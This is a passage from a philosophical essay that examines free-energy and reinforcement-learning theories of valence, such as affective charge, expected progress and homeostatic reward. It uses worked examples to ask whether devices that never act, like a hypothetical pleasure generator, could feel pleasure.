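Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, reach the same conclusion in a related theory. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and its set point, and reward as a reduction in drive. They compare the animal's life to a hill walk with a fixed start and finish, where the net change in height is the same on every route. Likewise, if rewards count equally whenever they come, their total depends only on the animal's first and last states. An animal maximising this total would have no reason to avoid dangerous states along the way, so they conclude that animals need to discount later rewards. They also propose that drive is equivalent to surprise, which brings their theory close to Joffily and Coricelli's.

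Discounting can make the five-second cycle look worthwhile, but it doesn't change how much pleasure the device has had. If each second counts for 90 per cent of the one before, the cycle is worth about +0.8 to a device deciding whether to begin. To a device looking back from the end, with older seconds counting for less, it is worth about −0.9.

The total need not be zero if the strength of a feeling isn't proportional to the rate. If strength grew with the square root of the rate, the bad second would count as −2, and each cycle would total +2. If losses feel worse than equal gains feel good, as the exam results suggest, each cycle's total would be negative. Either change would give up the simple definition, which equates valence with the rate.

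### Progress that the system has come to expect

In Van de Cruys's version, where valence is r − r̂, a steady fall in F becomes neutral once the system expects it. Suppose F falls by 1 every second. The system at first expects no progress, then moves its expectation halfway towards the actual rate each second. Its valence is +1, then +0.5, then +0.25, and soon close to zero, although F is still falling at the same rate. The total approaches +2. When the fall stops, the system still expects it to continue, so valence is −1, then −0.5, then −0.25, which brings the total back towards zero. Under this learning rule, total valence is always twice the net change in expectation.

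A system that never learns can have positive valence forever. If it always expects its errors to grow by 0.5 a second but they stay constant, its valence remains at +0.5, even though nothing improves.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a similar loophole for programs that learn from reward. They define

happiness = R + δV′ − V

where R is the reward just received, V and V′ are the agent's estimates of its future rewards before and after receiving it, and δ is a discount factor. Suppose the reward is always 1 and δ is 0.9. The correct estimate is then 10, and happiness is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, because only luck can make it happy and good and bad luck cancel out. But if its estimate is stuck at 8, its happiness is 1 + 7.2 − 8 = +0.2 at every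 step.

They add that an agent whose estimates were always this pessimistic would not act sensibly, and that pessimism can make an agent less happy. In one of their examples, staying put gives no reward, while leaving gives a reward of −1 and then 2 at every later step. A pessimist stays and has a happiness of zero. A more optimistic agent leaves, has one bad step, and is then happy until its estimates catch up with the rewards.

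Daswani and Leike set consciousness aside and use "pleasure" to mean the reward itself, so in their terms a well-informed agent could have constant pleasure and no happiness. Van de Cruys can't make this distinction, because for him the comparison with expectation is what makes a feeling good.

### Confidence that starts afresh

Affective charge has a similar limit if confidence carries over from one occasion to the next. Each update subtracts the charge from β, the inverse of precision, so the total charge is β at the start minus β at the end. Since β has to stay above zero, the total for an animal that starts with a β of 1 always stays below +1. In the earlier example with two plans, evidence for the better plan produced a charge of +0.14. If the animal keeps receiving the same evidence, the next charges are +0.11, +0.08 and +0.06, because it already trusts the plan.

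If β instead resets to its starting value before each trial, as in Hesp and colleagues' maze agent without its upper level, the full charge recurs on each trial. Over 64 trials, an animal reset this way could accumulate a charge of about +9.

Whether the system has gained any pleasure overall depends on whether the reset feels bad. Between trials, the system's confidence drops by exactly as much as the last trial raised it. If every drop in confidence feels bad, the total is again zero. But affective charge comes from evidence about plans, and a reset involves no evidence, so the reset has no charge under the formula.

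Under Joffily and Coricelli's continuous definition, a jump in free energy (F) is unpleasant whatever causes it. But their simulation compares F between trials, so a learner restored from an early copy, including its record of the last F, would register no rise.

Forgetting suggests that a reset need not hurt. A man with severe memory loss might learn every morning that he has a new granddaughter. He would be delighted each time, and losing the knowledge overnight wouldn't distress him. So a theory of valence should probably count only the changes that a system registers. Repeated resets could then produce unlimited pleasure, just as they would renew the man's grief every morning if the news were of a death. But he would be enjoying the same news repeatedly rather than continuously.

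### Why not stay in a dark room?

The dark-room problem also bears on whether lasting comfort could be lasting pleasure. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* reports a version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He concludes that, because a dark room has limited appeal, perception and action must do more than reduce surprise.

The usual reply is that animals expect to eat and move about. This depends on surprise being relative to a creature's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* contrasts surprise in this sense with how unpredictable the creature's states are in themselves. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* states the reply in terms of G, and adds that a bat, unlike a person, might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

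Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that seeks out the dark is just as optimistic in this sense, since it also expects to end up in its characteristic states.

The appeal to models answers the objection about behaviour, but it makes the principle harder to test, because one can explain almost any habit by positing a suitable model. It also leaves open how it feels to be in the room. If pleasure were a low level of F, a bat in a suitable cave could be in bliss for as long as it stayed there. On the rate theory, the bat's valence is zero once its F stops falling. But the theory also implies that valence is zero for a prisoner whose F has risen to a very high level and stopped there, which is much harder to believe.

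### Recurring needs and new things to learn

Solms writes that a real organism can never attain the state of rest it strives for, which he calls "Nirvana", because its body and surroundings are always changing. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* goes further and argues that the organism's goal is to keep the process going, so it makes no sense to call the goal unobtainable.

Constant change explains why pleasures recur, but it doesn't make total valence grow. Suppose a person's hunger rises by 5 units over five hours and a meal removes it in 20 minutes. Valence is −1 an hour for the five hours of hunger and +15 an hour during the meal, so the total is again zero. A second meal straight afterwards wouldn't raise it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an animal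 already at its set point gets a negative reward from anything more.

Solms's theory allows a net gain in pleasure, because it says that an animal feels only its most pressing need. If the person was absorbed in work for four of the five hours, they felt only one unit of the rising hunger but all five units of relief, so the total is +4. The theory would also allow a net loss if they felt the hunger and were then too busy to notice the meal.

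Mistaken predictions can also separate pleasure from actual improvement. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate from taste how much a food will reduce their drive. This would explain why animals want saccharin, which has no calories, and why food injected into a vein isn't rewarding even though it meets a need. In their formula, a hungry animal could get the same reward from every sip of saccharin while its hunger stayed the same. If felt pleasure follows this kind of estimate, as Fernández Velasco and Loev's view would suggest, it could continue as long as the mistake did.

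Kiverstein and colleagues describe finding new things to learn as a healthier way to keep pleasure going. They cite a study in which infants aged seven to eight months were most likely to look away from sequences of events that were too simple or too complex. In the simple rate theory, however, a new puzzle has to raise F before solving it can lower F, so the total is still zero.

Novelty helps more if valence is progress compared with expectation. Someone who takes up pottery may expect little and improve quickly, then do the same with chess, without losing their higher expectations about pottery. But success in one activity raises expectations about others. Kiverstein and colleagues consider this a useful feature of mood, but someone who has learned to expect rapid progress in every new hobby will get less pleasure from the next one. Kiverstein and colleagues also warn that a rigidly positive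 mood is harmful because it eventually leads people to choose the wrong actions.

*The Predictive Dynamics of Happiness and Well-Being* (Miller, Rietveld and Kiverstein, 2021) uses changes in prediction error to explain both momentary happiness and long-term well-being. In this account, mental health depends on how well a person's predictive model regulates action, and valence helps people avoid rigid patterns of thinking, feeling and acting. Well-being in this sense can last, since a person can keep regulating their actions well through any number of ups and downs. But it is different from the largest possible sum of pleasure, which a hedonist might want, and the simple rate theory doesn't allow that sum to keep growing.

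### Chronic pain, bliss and contentment

Some feelings seem to stay good or bad without anything getting better or worse. Chronic pain, for example, can last for years. If its valence were −0.01 a minute throughout, F would have to rise by more than 5,000 in a year, and no plausible change in what the person believes or senses would account for that rise.

A defender could say that chronic pain consists of flare-ups, but the theory would then imply that people with chronic pain feel as much pleasure as displeasure from it, which they would probably deny. F can't keep rising unless it also falls, and the pleasure of relief during the falls should add up to as much as the displeasure of the flare-ups.

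The expected-rate version does better, as long as the expectation can't adapt. If the body always expects damage to heal and it never does, r is zero and r̂ stays positive, so valence remains negative. This resembles Solms's view that experience can't override the body's predictions about vital needs. The theory would still have to explain why people get used to so many other disappointments.

Affective charge can also remain negative. If the animal with two plans keeps receiving evidence against the better one, its charge goes from −0.30 to −0.38 and levels off at about −0.46, as long as the values of G stay the same. Positive charge fades as the animal becomes nearly certain of the better plan, but each setback leaves it undecided, and the next one pushes it towards the worse plan again. This could describe some forms of despair, though it isn't clear that a constant ache keeps supplying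 evidence about plans.

Bliss is harder to explain. Some experienced meditators describe intense joy that lasts for much of a sitting. F could fall slowly for an hour as their attention settles, so the rate theory allows a faint pleasure of that length. But in the earlier example of the dry street, F fell by only 0.46 as the person revised their belief about the rain. If that took a second, an equally strong pleasure lasting an hour would require F to fall by more than 1,600. Giving up expectations of progress could bring relief as r̂ falls, but valence is neutral once r and r̂ are both zero. For valence to stay positive while r is zero, the meditator would have to keep expecting things to get worse.

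Calm contentment poses the same problem in a milder form. Joffily and Coricelli quote the philosopher Aaron Ben-Ze'ev's remark that "loss of misery does not produce a neutral state either, but happiness". This fits the first hour after a toothache stops, but someone sitting in the sun on an ordinary afternoon may be content without having just escaped anything. Some people are also happier than others year after year. Daswani and Leike admit that their definition doesn't explain these baselines, and suggest that differences in hormones and other brain chemistry might.

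One could classify contentment as a mood. Kiverstein and colleagues define a good mood as an expectation that F will fall faster and faster, which sounds more like excitement than contentment. Hesp and colleagues' inferred valence fits better, since it can stay positive when the charge is zero. Joffily and Coricelli describe their mood constant as a long-lasting "valenced level". That allows for contentment, but the constant isn't a rate of change in F, so it falls outside their definition of valence.

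## Do thinking and attending count as acting?

People laugh at jokes, solve anagrams in their heads and enjoy music while sitting almost still. This seems to count against Hesp and colleagues, who tie valence to confidence in one's own plans, but they can reply that thinking involves plans too. Someone stuck on an anagram can keep rearranging the letters or go back to the clue. These are policies with different values of expected free energy (G), though neither requires movement. If rearranging had seemed the better plan and the letters start to form a word, confidence rises and affective charge is positive, as it would be for an animal whose foraging was going well.

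### What makes a thought an action?

In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger (2017) points out that mental action has no obvious place in active inference. A bodily movement cancels a prediction error in the sensory signals from the limbs, but mental arithmetic doesn't move the limbs or change any sensory signals. He proposes that mental actions aim to change what the person knows. For example, someone adding 2 and 3 aims to know the sum.

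Pezzulo (2018), in a commentary on *The Problem of Mental Action*, explains how mental actions could compete with bodily ones. In his example, someone moving out of a rented flat has to leave the keys inside, so they want to be sure they have all their luggage before they shut the door. They can shut it straight away, run through the luggage in their head, or walk round the rooms again. The mental check is usually faster than the walk but more likely to miss something. In active inference, the agent can weigh the speed and reliability of these options as it would for any other policies. Pezzulo adds that a full theory would need to give the agent a model of its own beliefs and of how each mental action would change them.

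Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, describe attending as a mental action in which the higher levels of the brain's model predict how reliable certain lower-level signals will be, giving those signals more influence. For example, a listener trying to pick out the oboe in an orchestra gives more precision to errors about the oboe. Limanowski and Friston don't count every change of precision as a mental action. When visual neurons adapt to a change in contrast, the adjustment is local and no higher level has to predict it. By this criterion, a thermostat that learns how reliable its thermometer is performs no mental action, although Solms and Friston's equations describe it.

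The criterion also raises a problem for Hesp and colleagues, who call it "mental action" when their maze agent adjusts its confidence in its plans. Limanowski and Friston argue that a policy already includes an expectation about how reliable its consequences are. Choosing how much to trust one's policies would therefore take a further policy, which would need another, and so on. Hesp and colleagues' agent avoids this regress because it infers its confidence instead of choosing it, but then it is unclear why the adjustment counts as an action. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, reserve mental action for systems whose upper level has its own means of acting on the level below. They call metacognition "passive" when the upper level lacks such means, and cite Hesp and colleagues' model as an example.

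This doesn't undermine the reply about anagrams, because the policies themselves can be mental even if adjusting one's confidence in them is not an action.

### Could anything count against the reply?

Perceiving something usually involves attending to it. If every shift of attention is an action, people can hardly have a pleasant experience without acting, and the claim that pleasure requires action is almost trivial. Whenever someone enjoys something while lying still, a defender of the claim can posit an attention policy that was going well.

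Metzinger's own definition is much stricter. In a mental action, the person consciously represents a goal and could stop if they wanted to. He thinks this is rare, and classifies mind wandering as mental *behaviour*, because it runs automatically and people often don't notice it. He says that even daydreams people start on purpose typically slip out of their control. The reply fails on this definition, because daydreams are often pleasant.

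The mathematics sets an intermediate requirement, that the system select among alternatives that differ in G, whether or not it does so consciously. This excludes some creatures. In *Consciousness in active inference*, the philosopher George Deane considers the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. When it is hungry, it moves more and searches at random, whereas hungry ants, bees and rodents head for places where they have found food before. Deane concludes that the worm is unlikely to be conscious, because it acts without any sign of a deep model of what its actions will achieve. But we can't use the worm to confirm the requirement, because nobody knows independently whether worms feel anything.

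Vision research offers a better example of how to test claims about hidden actions. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image, and the viewer's experience alternates between the two. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) model these switches as choices about which image to attend to. The viewer gets evidence, which is right with probability 0.7, only from the attended image, and so gradually becomes less sure what the other image is. Attending to that other image would yield an average of 0.016 units of information when the viewer is 95% sure what it is, and 0.082 once that confidence has fallen to 50%. The viewer therefore has more and more reason to attend to it, and eventually switches.

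The model predicts that if experimenters attach a reward to one image, people should see that image for longer, but that lowering its contrast should cancel the advantage, because the image then provides less information. Whyte and colleagues say that active inference would be seriously challenged if reward and information did not trade off this way. They accept that individual differences would make the prediction hard to test outright. The prediction also concerns what people see rather than what they enjoy.

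Researchers running a similar test for pleasure would have to specify the mental policies before collecting data. They could teach people two ways of listening to a piece, such as following the tune or the bass, and then play passages that reward one way more than the other. Hesp and colleagues' theory implies that pleasure should rise when the music favours the way of listening with the lower G. A chord that is equally surprising either way should produce no charge, because it favours neither. The listeners in Cheung and colleagues' experiment liked surprising chords when they had been fairly sure what was coming. The theory explains that pleasure only if its defenders can give a good account of which way of listening those chords favoured.

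One could also test whether pleasure requires a system to use its confidence or only to have it. When Shah and Pashea's trust-game agent could track its confidence but not use it, its choices were less decisive, as if it were picking from more than twice as many equally likely options. That version lacks what pleasure requires if pleasure consists in using confidence, but not if the estimate is enough. No one has found a clear human equivalent, but a person whose feelings rose and fell normally without influencing any decision or shift of attention would be strong evidence that the estimate is enough.

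### When the body cannot move

Some people can barely move but still have experiences. They differ in how much else they have lost.

| Condition | Movement | Feedback | Action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness under neuromuscular block | No voluntary movement | The senses still work, but attempts to move change nothing | Intact |
| Locked-in syndrome | Usually only the eyes or eyelids | Largely intact | Intact, though it has to adapt |
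| Dreaming in REM sleep | Very little | Mostly cut off from the world | Active, but unreliable about consequences |

Surgical patients who are aware under neuromuscular block have lost only the ability to move, and can still plan to shout or lift a hand. On Balduzzi's account, the drug acts outside the boundary of the system that has the experience and leaves signals from the body intact. According to Deane, starting a movement involves briefly giving less weight to evidence that the arm is still, so that the prediction of movement can come true. In these patients the arm doesn't move, so each attempt becomes evidence that their plans don't work. Hesp and colleagues' theory therefore implies that they would be distressed even without pain. But these cases are known for suffering and provide little evidence about pleasure.

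Locked-in syndrome usually results from damage to the brainstem and leaves a person conscious but paralysed, often able to communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients* (2011), Bruno and colleagues analysed replies from 65 members of a French patients' association, 47 of whom described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Many of the people they invited did not reply, so the true proportion of happy patients may be lower, but the survey is strong evidence that happiness does not require much bodily movement.

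The respondents who had been locked in longer were more likely to be happy. Hesp and colleagues could explain this by saying that people first rely on an action model full of plans that no longer work, then gradually learn what they can still do, such as converse through eye movements. Van de Cruys could explain it equally well by saying that they come to expect less progress. Either way, these patients still make choices and have spent most of their lives acting, so their happiness doesn't show that someone without an action model could be happy.

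Dreamers lie still and also receive little feedback from the world, yet in their dreams they run from pursuers, search for lost rooms and argue with relatives. They seem to form real plans for these actions, since people with REM sleep behaviour disorder act out their dreams. Whyte and colleagues suggest this may happen because the brain fails to suppress the precision of signals about the body's position.

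Whyte and colleagues also offer a possible explanation of why dreams are so strange. During REM sleep, the brain has high acetylcholine, which keeps the different levels of their model communicating, but low noradrenaline, which makes predictions about what comes next imprecise, so one scene can turn into almost any other. In non-REM sleep, acetylcholine is also low, which effectively disconnects the upper level and could explain why people report fewer dreams from it.

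If so, the dreamer's action model is still running but predicts consequences poorly. On Hesp and colleagues' theory, this should weaken feelings, because good and bad plans look more alike when their predicted consequences are less precise, so their values of G move closer together. Suppose that for the animal with two plans, G is (1.8, 2.2) in its dreams instead of (1, 3). Evidence against the better plan then produces a charge of only −0.10, compared with −0.30 when the animal is awake. But nightmares can be as frightening as anything in waking life. A defender could say that dreams make the change from one scene to the next imprecise but leave the immediate danger clear. That is possible, but someone would have to show that the consequences of fleeing stay precise in a nightmare even though so much else becomes imprecise.

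### When the sense of acting fades

Deep meditation and psychedelic drugs seem to provide a harder test, because people in these states sometimes report that no one is left to act. But a system can have an action model without a sense of being an agent. Friston and colleagues imagine a fish that swims after its food but believes the water is carrying it to the food. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa suggest that a sense of agency requires the further belief that one's actions depend on what is going on inside one.

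Sandved-Smith and Da Costa measure its strength by how much information a system believes its internal states carry about its actions. Suppose a person is equally likely to intend to move or to stay still. If they believe that their hand does what they intend 90% of the time, the measure is 0.37. If they believe it does so only half the time, the measure is zero, even if the hand always does what they intend. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that the measure will track how people behave in a task where they work out which of several moving squares they control.

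In the early stages of meditation, people perform many mental actions, such as noticing that their attention has drifted and returning it to the breath. Deane describes this as learning to withdraw precision from one's preferences. An itch normally gives high precision to a policy of scratching, but a practised meditator can feel the itch without acting on it. Deane contrasts this with depersonalisation disorder, in which people feel detached from themselves and the world looks flat. He explains the disorder as an inferred *loss* of control, where the person no longer expects any action to make a difference.

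If meditators stop caring whether they scratch, the policies of scratching and not scratching have nearly the same G. Affective charge then stays close to zero whatever happens, because evidence for one policy over the other no longer shifts the person towards a better or worse policy. This is a reasonable account of equanimity, but it doesn't explain the intense joy that some meditators report, which needs a source of positive charge.

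Deane's main test is the loss of self that people report on strong psychedelics, especially 5-MeO-DMT. One user he quotes wrote, "There was no me. There was no ego." According to a model by Carhart-Harris and Friston, these drugs reduce the precision of the brain's high-level beliefs, so prediction errors it would normally explain away reach much higher levels of processing. Deane suggests that the consequences of one's own actions and thoughts then become so unpredictable that the brain stops modelling itself as their cause.

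Valence remains and is often extreme. People describe bliss and surrender when the loss of self is complete, and intense fear when it is incomplete. Deane gives two reasons for the bliss. The drug weakens preferences that the person could not satisfy, which ends the suffering they caused. It also makes sensory signals seem highly precise, so the brain infers that it is learning a great deal, and even the folds in a pair of trousers can seem profound. This apparent learning accounts for the positive valence that equanimity lacks, as long as the brain treats it as a success of its current policy.

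Deane concludes that the evaluation of the action model survives the loss of self and is the most basic part of experience. The argument is partly circular, because people still feeling something is evidence that the evaluation survives only if feeling is the evaluation, which is what Deane set out to show. The account also has to explain why unpredictable consequences lead to flatness in depersonalisation, terror in some drug experiences and bliss in others. Deane has answers for all three, but they would be more convincing if someone's loss of preferences were measured separately, before asking how they felt.

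Loss of self is good evidence that pleasure doesn't require a *sense* of acting. Pleasure may still require an action model, since nobody has shown that people in these states lack one. They could be shifting their attention without experiencing themselves as doing it.

### What makes a belief conscious?

Whyte and colleagues connect action to consciousness in general. They reviewed active-inference models of vision, emotion and attention. In all of them, the beliefs that best matched what people experience were those that drove the choice of a policy, in particular the choice of what to report. Whyte and colleagues propose that a belief is conscious if it *can* inform such a choice. The belief must be precise enough to distinguish between the options and must outlast momentary changes in sensory signals. On this view, someone watching the rain from bed is conscious of it because the belief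 could affect whether they take an umbrella, even if they never get up.

Their slogan is "To See is to Look", where looking includes shifting attention without moving the eyes. If a person gave no precision to their senses, their conscious experience could change only in ways they already expected, as when someone counts silently. They also predict that people will become aware of something sooner if they have chosen to attend to it. They contrast this with two rival theories, global workspace theory and integrated information theory, in which action has no explicit role.

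Whyte and colleagues require only that a system compare policies, while Deane also requires it to estimate how far it can trust them. A creature much like us that had policies but a fixed level of confidence in them could be conscious according to Whyte and colleagues but not according to Deane. Other work in active inference depends less on action. *Awareness of being*, a paper that models mindfulness and mind wandering, discusses a theory in which awareness arises when a model of the world comes to include its own capacity for knowing.

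Whyte and colleagues claim that their condition is necessary and sufficient only for humans and for animals with similar brains, and they take no position on systems built very differently. If the condition applied to every system, the learner at the slot machine would have no experience, because its beliefs cannot inform a choice. It could still have the falling F that Joffily and Coricelli identify with positive valence, but there would be no experience for the falling F to make pleasant.

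## Would these theories rule out a pleasure generator that never acts?

Hesp and colleagues' theory suggests a short argument against a pleasure generator that has no plans:

1. Valence is affective charge.
2. Affective charge requires an action model, with at least two policies that differ in expected free energy (G).
3. The generator has no action model.
4. So the generator has no valence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to deny one of them. Joffily and Coricelli define valence as a fall in free energy (F), which needs no action model, so they would deny that valence is affective charge. A generator could also be built with an action model and still never act, so whether the argument applies depends on the design.

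### Four designs

The passive learner has no policies and only receives inputs, which its builder makes steadily easier to predict. The disconnected planner has an action model and chooses between policies, but its outputs are not connected to anything. The closed simulation is a sealed computer that runs both an agent and the agent's world. The frozen device is a copy of a pleased brain or program, halted at one moment. Bostrom's definition of hedonium as matter in an optimal "configuration" could suggest something like the frozen device, which would need very few resources to run.

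The table assumes that each device is otherwise capable of having feelings. Its last two rows give the verdicts of Solms and Balduzzi.

| What valence is | Passive learner | Disconnected planner | Closed simulation | Frozen device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in F | Yes, while F falls | Yes, while F falls | Yes, while the agent's F falls | No |
| Progress beyond expectation | Yes, while progress beats expectation | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | No, and possibly negative |
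| Affective charge | No | Yes, if its inputs favour the better plan | Yes, when the agent's better plan works | No |
| Inferred valence | Only if built in | Yes, after enough positive charge | Yes, after enough positive charge | Only if a stored belief is enough |
| Utility minus expected utility | Yes, when an input beats expectations | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | No |
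| Rising confidence about competing needs | No | Yes, if it has such needs | Yes | No |
| Change in responsiveness | No | Only if it can sustain itself | No | No |

Suppose the passive learner's inputs are coin tosses, and its builder gradually biases the coin until it lands heads 99 per cent of the time. If the learner keeps up with the bias, its average surprise falls from 0.69 to 0.06 nats. Under Joffily and Coricelli's definition, it has positive valence while its surprise is falling, as their slot-machine learner did, but the total is only about 0.64, and would be the same if the coin were biased towards tails.

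The formula in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* gives a different result because it includes preferences. If the learner's preferences assign 0.9 to heads and 0.1 to tails, the valence of a head falls from +1.10 to +0.02 as heads become more predictable. The occasional tail then has a valence of −2.18. If the learner knows the odds, its average valence is zero whatever the coin's bias, so more predictable inputs only make its pleasures smaller.

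Under three of the other theories, the passive learner has no valence. In the first, it has no affective charge because it has no policies. In Solms's theory, it has no competing needs to rank, although his precision equation alone would allow its confidence to rise. In Balduzzi's theory, nothing it does sustains it.

The disconnected planner is a better test of whether pleasure requires action. If the builder only cut the planner's outputs, the planner would soon get evidence that its plans were failing, as patients do when they are awake but paralysed during surgery. But the builder could also give the planner the inputs that successful actions would have produced.

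Solms and colleagues describe an agent that updates its beliefs only from its history of observations and its built-in preferences, and whose program runs the same way every time it starts. Suppose an experimenter records every observation in a run where the agent finds food, then plays the recording to a copy whose outputs are disconnected. The copy would choose the same actions, form the same beliefs and gain confidence at the same moments. If the agent's affect is its changing confidence, the copy has the same affect, even though its actions change nothing.

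Affective charge works the same way. The animal in the earlier example had a charge of +0.14 because its observations supported the better of its two plans, and the calculation didn't include whether it was moving. Friston and colleagues make a related point about systems they call "strange", whose active states do not directly influence their internal states. In these systems, the same sensory signals would lead to the same internal activity whether or not the active states affected the world.

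Someone who thinks pleasure requires action could object that the original agent controls what happens next, while the copy would have received the same observations whatever it did. Solms and colleagues say that their agent both has an effect on its body and world and feels that it does. But they also hold that an agent misled by a false signal of food would have the pleasant feelings that go with its optimistic belief. It is hard to see why a false belief about control would prevent pleasure if a false belief about food does not.

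For Balduzzi it matters whether the planner can sustain itself, and his definitions leave this unclear. The system's actions must affect a variable for it to count as essential. In his experiment on a body running out of energy, he cut the link between its actions and its energy reserve. By his definition, the reserve then stopped being an essential variable, but he still counted the effects of its falling signal as valence. He could reply that the cut resembles restraint, since he counts a restrained animal as self-sustaining. That would cover a temporary cut, but not a device that was never connected to anything it could maintain. The body in his experiment also felt increasingly bad as its reserve ran down, so it would be a poor model for a pleasure generator.

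Under most of these theories, the closed simulation is an ordinary agent, and its virtual actions count because they change what it senses next. Balduzzi disagrees because the computer running it gets its power from outside. On his view, a program could represent a contented body in perfect detail without producing any contentment.

Nearly every theory rules out the frozen device as a pleasure generator, for reasons that have little to do with action. Its F doesn't fall, it makes no updates, and its uncertainty doesn't change. Balduzzi says that a signal held constant is not felt. A fully halted device also has zero responsiveness, which places it in the terminal set, so on his theory a frozen copy of a person at their happiest moment would be equivalent to a corpse.

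Under Van de Cruys's formula, the frozen device could even be displeased. If it expected progress of 0.1 when it stopped, its actual progress is now zero, so its valence is −0.1. Fernández Velasco and Loev identify valence with expected progress, so on their view the same stored expectation could be pleasant forever. Both results assume that a frozen device still expects something. It seems more natural to say that it contains a record of an expectation, as a diary does.

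### Affective charge with only one plan

Suppose a builder gives the generator just one policy, such as continuing to run. There is no alternative to that policy, so its probability is 1 before each observation and 1 afterwards. Then

AC = (1 − 1) × G = 0

whatever the value of G. The device's prospects could become wonderful or terrible without producing any charge. Adding policies that all have the same G wouldn't help, because what some lose in probability the others gain, and the products cancel.

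This result supports the argument against a generator without plans, but it also shows that a builder would only have to add one more policy with a different G. The disconnected planner could therefore be very simple, with two policies and a supply of inputs that favour the better one. Anyone who finds it absurd that such a device could feel pleasure has a reason to doubt that affective charge is sufficient for valence, even if it is necessary.

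The upper layer of Hesp and colleagues' model creates a different problem. It contains a belief about whether valence is positive or negative, and it assumes that valence sometimes changes by itself. The printed probabilities are 0.3 for a change from negative to positive at each step, and 0.2 for a change back. Let p be the device's current belief that its valence is positive. If a charge of zero favours neither possibility, the belief at the next step is

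p′ = 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

The belief stops changing when p′ equals p, which happens at 0.6. If a device starts out certain that its valence is negative, the probability it gives to positive valence rises to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.53, and keeps approaching 0.6. So a device that has only one policy and has never had any affective charge ends up 60 per cent confident that its valence is positive. If the builder lowered the probability of changing back to negative valence from 0.2 to 0.01, the device's confidence would settle at 97 per cent.

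This belief is false, but a false belief can still be pleasant. Someone who misreads a lottery ticket and thinks they have won feels real delight until they check the numbers. Similarly, in Balduzzi's theory, pain in a missing limb can be real even though the signal behind it is misleading.

The lottery player's belief, however, is about their circumstances, and they feel pleasure in response to it. A false belief that one is feeling pleasure is different, because the pleasure is then absent. Hesp and colleagues describe valence as a belief about subjective fitness, or how well the creature is doing, which is more like the lottery player's belief. Someone defending the device could therefore say that the device is wrong about its fitness but really feels pleasure.

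In that case, the belief should make some difference to the device. In Hesp and colleagues' maze agent, a belief in positive valence raises precision, so the agent commits more firmly to its better plans. If a device has only one plan, that plan has a probability of 1 at any precision, so raising precision changes nothing. Balduzzi's simulated body likewise had a valence of zero when its pain receptors fired without affecting its responsiveness.

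The belief also isn't based on anything that happened to the device. It is like the forecast of a meteorologist who has lost every instrument and relies on the fact that it rains on 60 per cent of days. That forecast may be reasonable, but it uses no information about today's weather. So the built-in reading probably isn't pleasure, though the equations don't rule that out. Hesp and colleagues could exclude the reading by requiring that the belief be able to affect a choice, a condition close to the one Whyte and colleagues propose for consciousness.

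### Failing to act and failing to model action

A creature that acted only by reflex would have no affective charge, however much it did, because it would never compare policies. The disconnected planner does compare them, so it can have plenty of affective charge without acting on the world.

Balduzzi's theory can give the opposite answer in both cases. It requires no generative model, so the creature that lives by reflex could have valence if it finds food, depends on its reserves and has internal signals of how they are changing. A disconnected planner that runs on mains power could not, however sophisticated its plans. It is therefore misleading to say that both theories make pleasure depend on action. The builder has to give the device alternatives to compare to meet Hesp and colleagues' requirements, and something to maintain to meet Balduzzi's.

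Sandved-Smith and Da Costa point out that a strange system can infer its actions without being able to infer that it causes them. The disconnected planner could likewise have a charge when an expected movement seems to occur, without ever believing that it is an agent.

*The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) connects action to experience more directly and calls consciousness "inherently agential". One of its two arguments is that a system without active states would have no observable effect on anything, so no *detectably* conscious system can lack them. Friston and colleagues similarly argue that the free energy principle does not support panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because claims about minds can only concern systems that act.

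These are good reasons not to claim that a particular silent object is conscious, but they don't show that it isn't. To rule out pleasure in the generator, one would need a reason why its internal activity couldn't be pleasant, not just a reason why nobody could detect it.

The other argument compares breathing with the heartbeat. People are usually aware of their chest moving when they breathe but not of their heart beating. *The inner screen model of consciousness* says this is because people can attend to the sensations of breathing, and concludes that we are only aware of what we can control or select. But people can also change their breathing at will, and many notice their heartbeat when lying in a quiet room, which weakens the comparison. A counterexample would also be hard to find, because people have to attend to a sensation to report it.

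Even if the argument succeeds, the action it requires takes place inside the brain. One part of the brain regulates how strongly signals affect another part, which is the paper's account of attention. A generator with no outputs could meet this requirement if one of its parts regulated the rest in the same way. The requirement excludes a passive learner whose design fixes how it weighs its inputs, but not every device that never acts on the outside world.

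### Is valence the same thing as the quantity?

The argument against the generator begins with the premise that valence *is* affective charge. This could mean that the two are the same thing, as water is H₂O. It could instead mean that affective charge tracks valence, or that rising confidence normally causes pleasure.

The absence of affective charge would rule out valence if the two were identical, or if valence always consisted in affective charge. If affective charge only measured valence, valence could exist without it, just as a room without a thermometer still has a temperature. If affective charge causes pleasure, its absence rules out pleasure only if nothing else can cause it, and Hesp and colleagues' equations give no reason to believe that.

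The other theories differ in which of these claims they make. Solms comes closest to an identity claim when he writes that falling uncertainty "just is" good from the organism's own perspective. Van de Cruys also identifies valence with the dynamics of error. Balduzzi states that valence arises *only* in self-sustaining subjects. By contrast, *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* says its formula "tracks" people's positive and negative experiences. On that description, a device might still have such experiences even if the formula can't be calculated for it.

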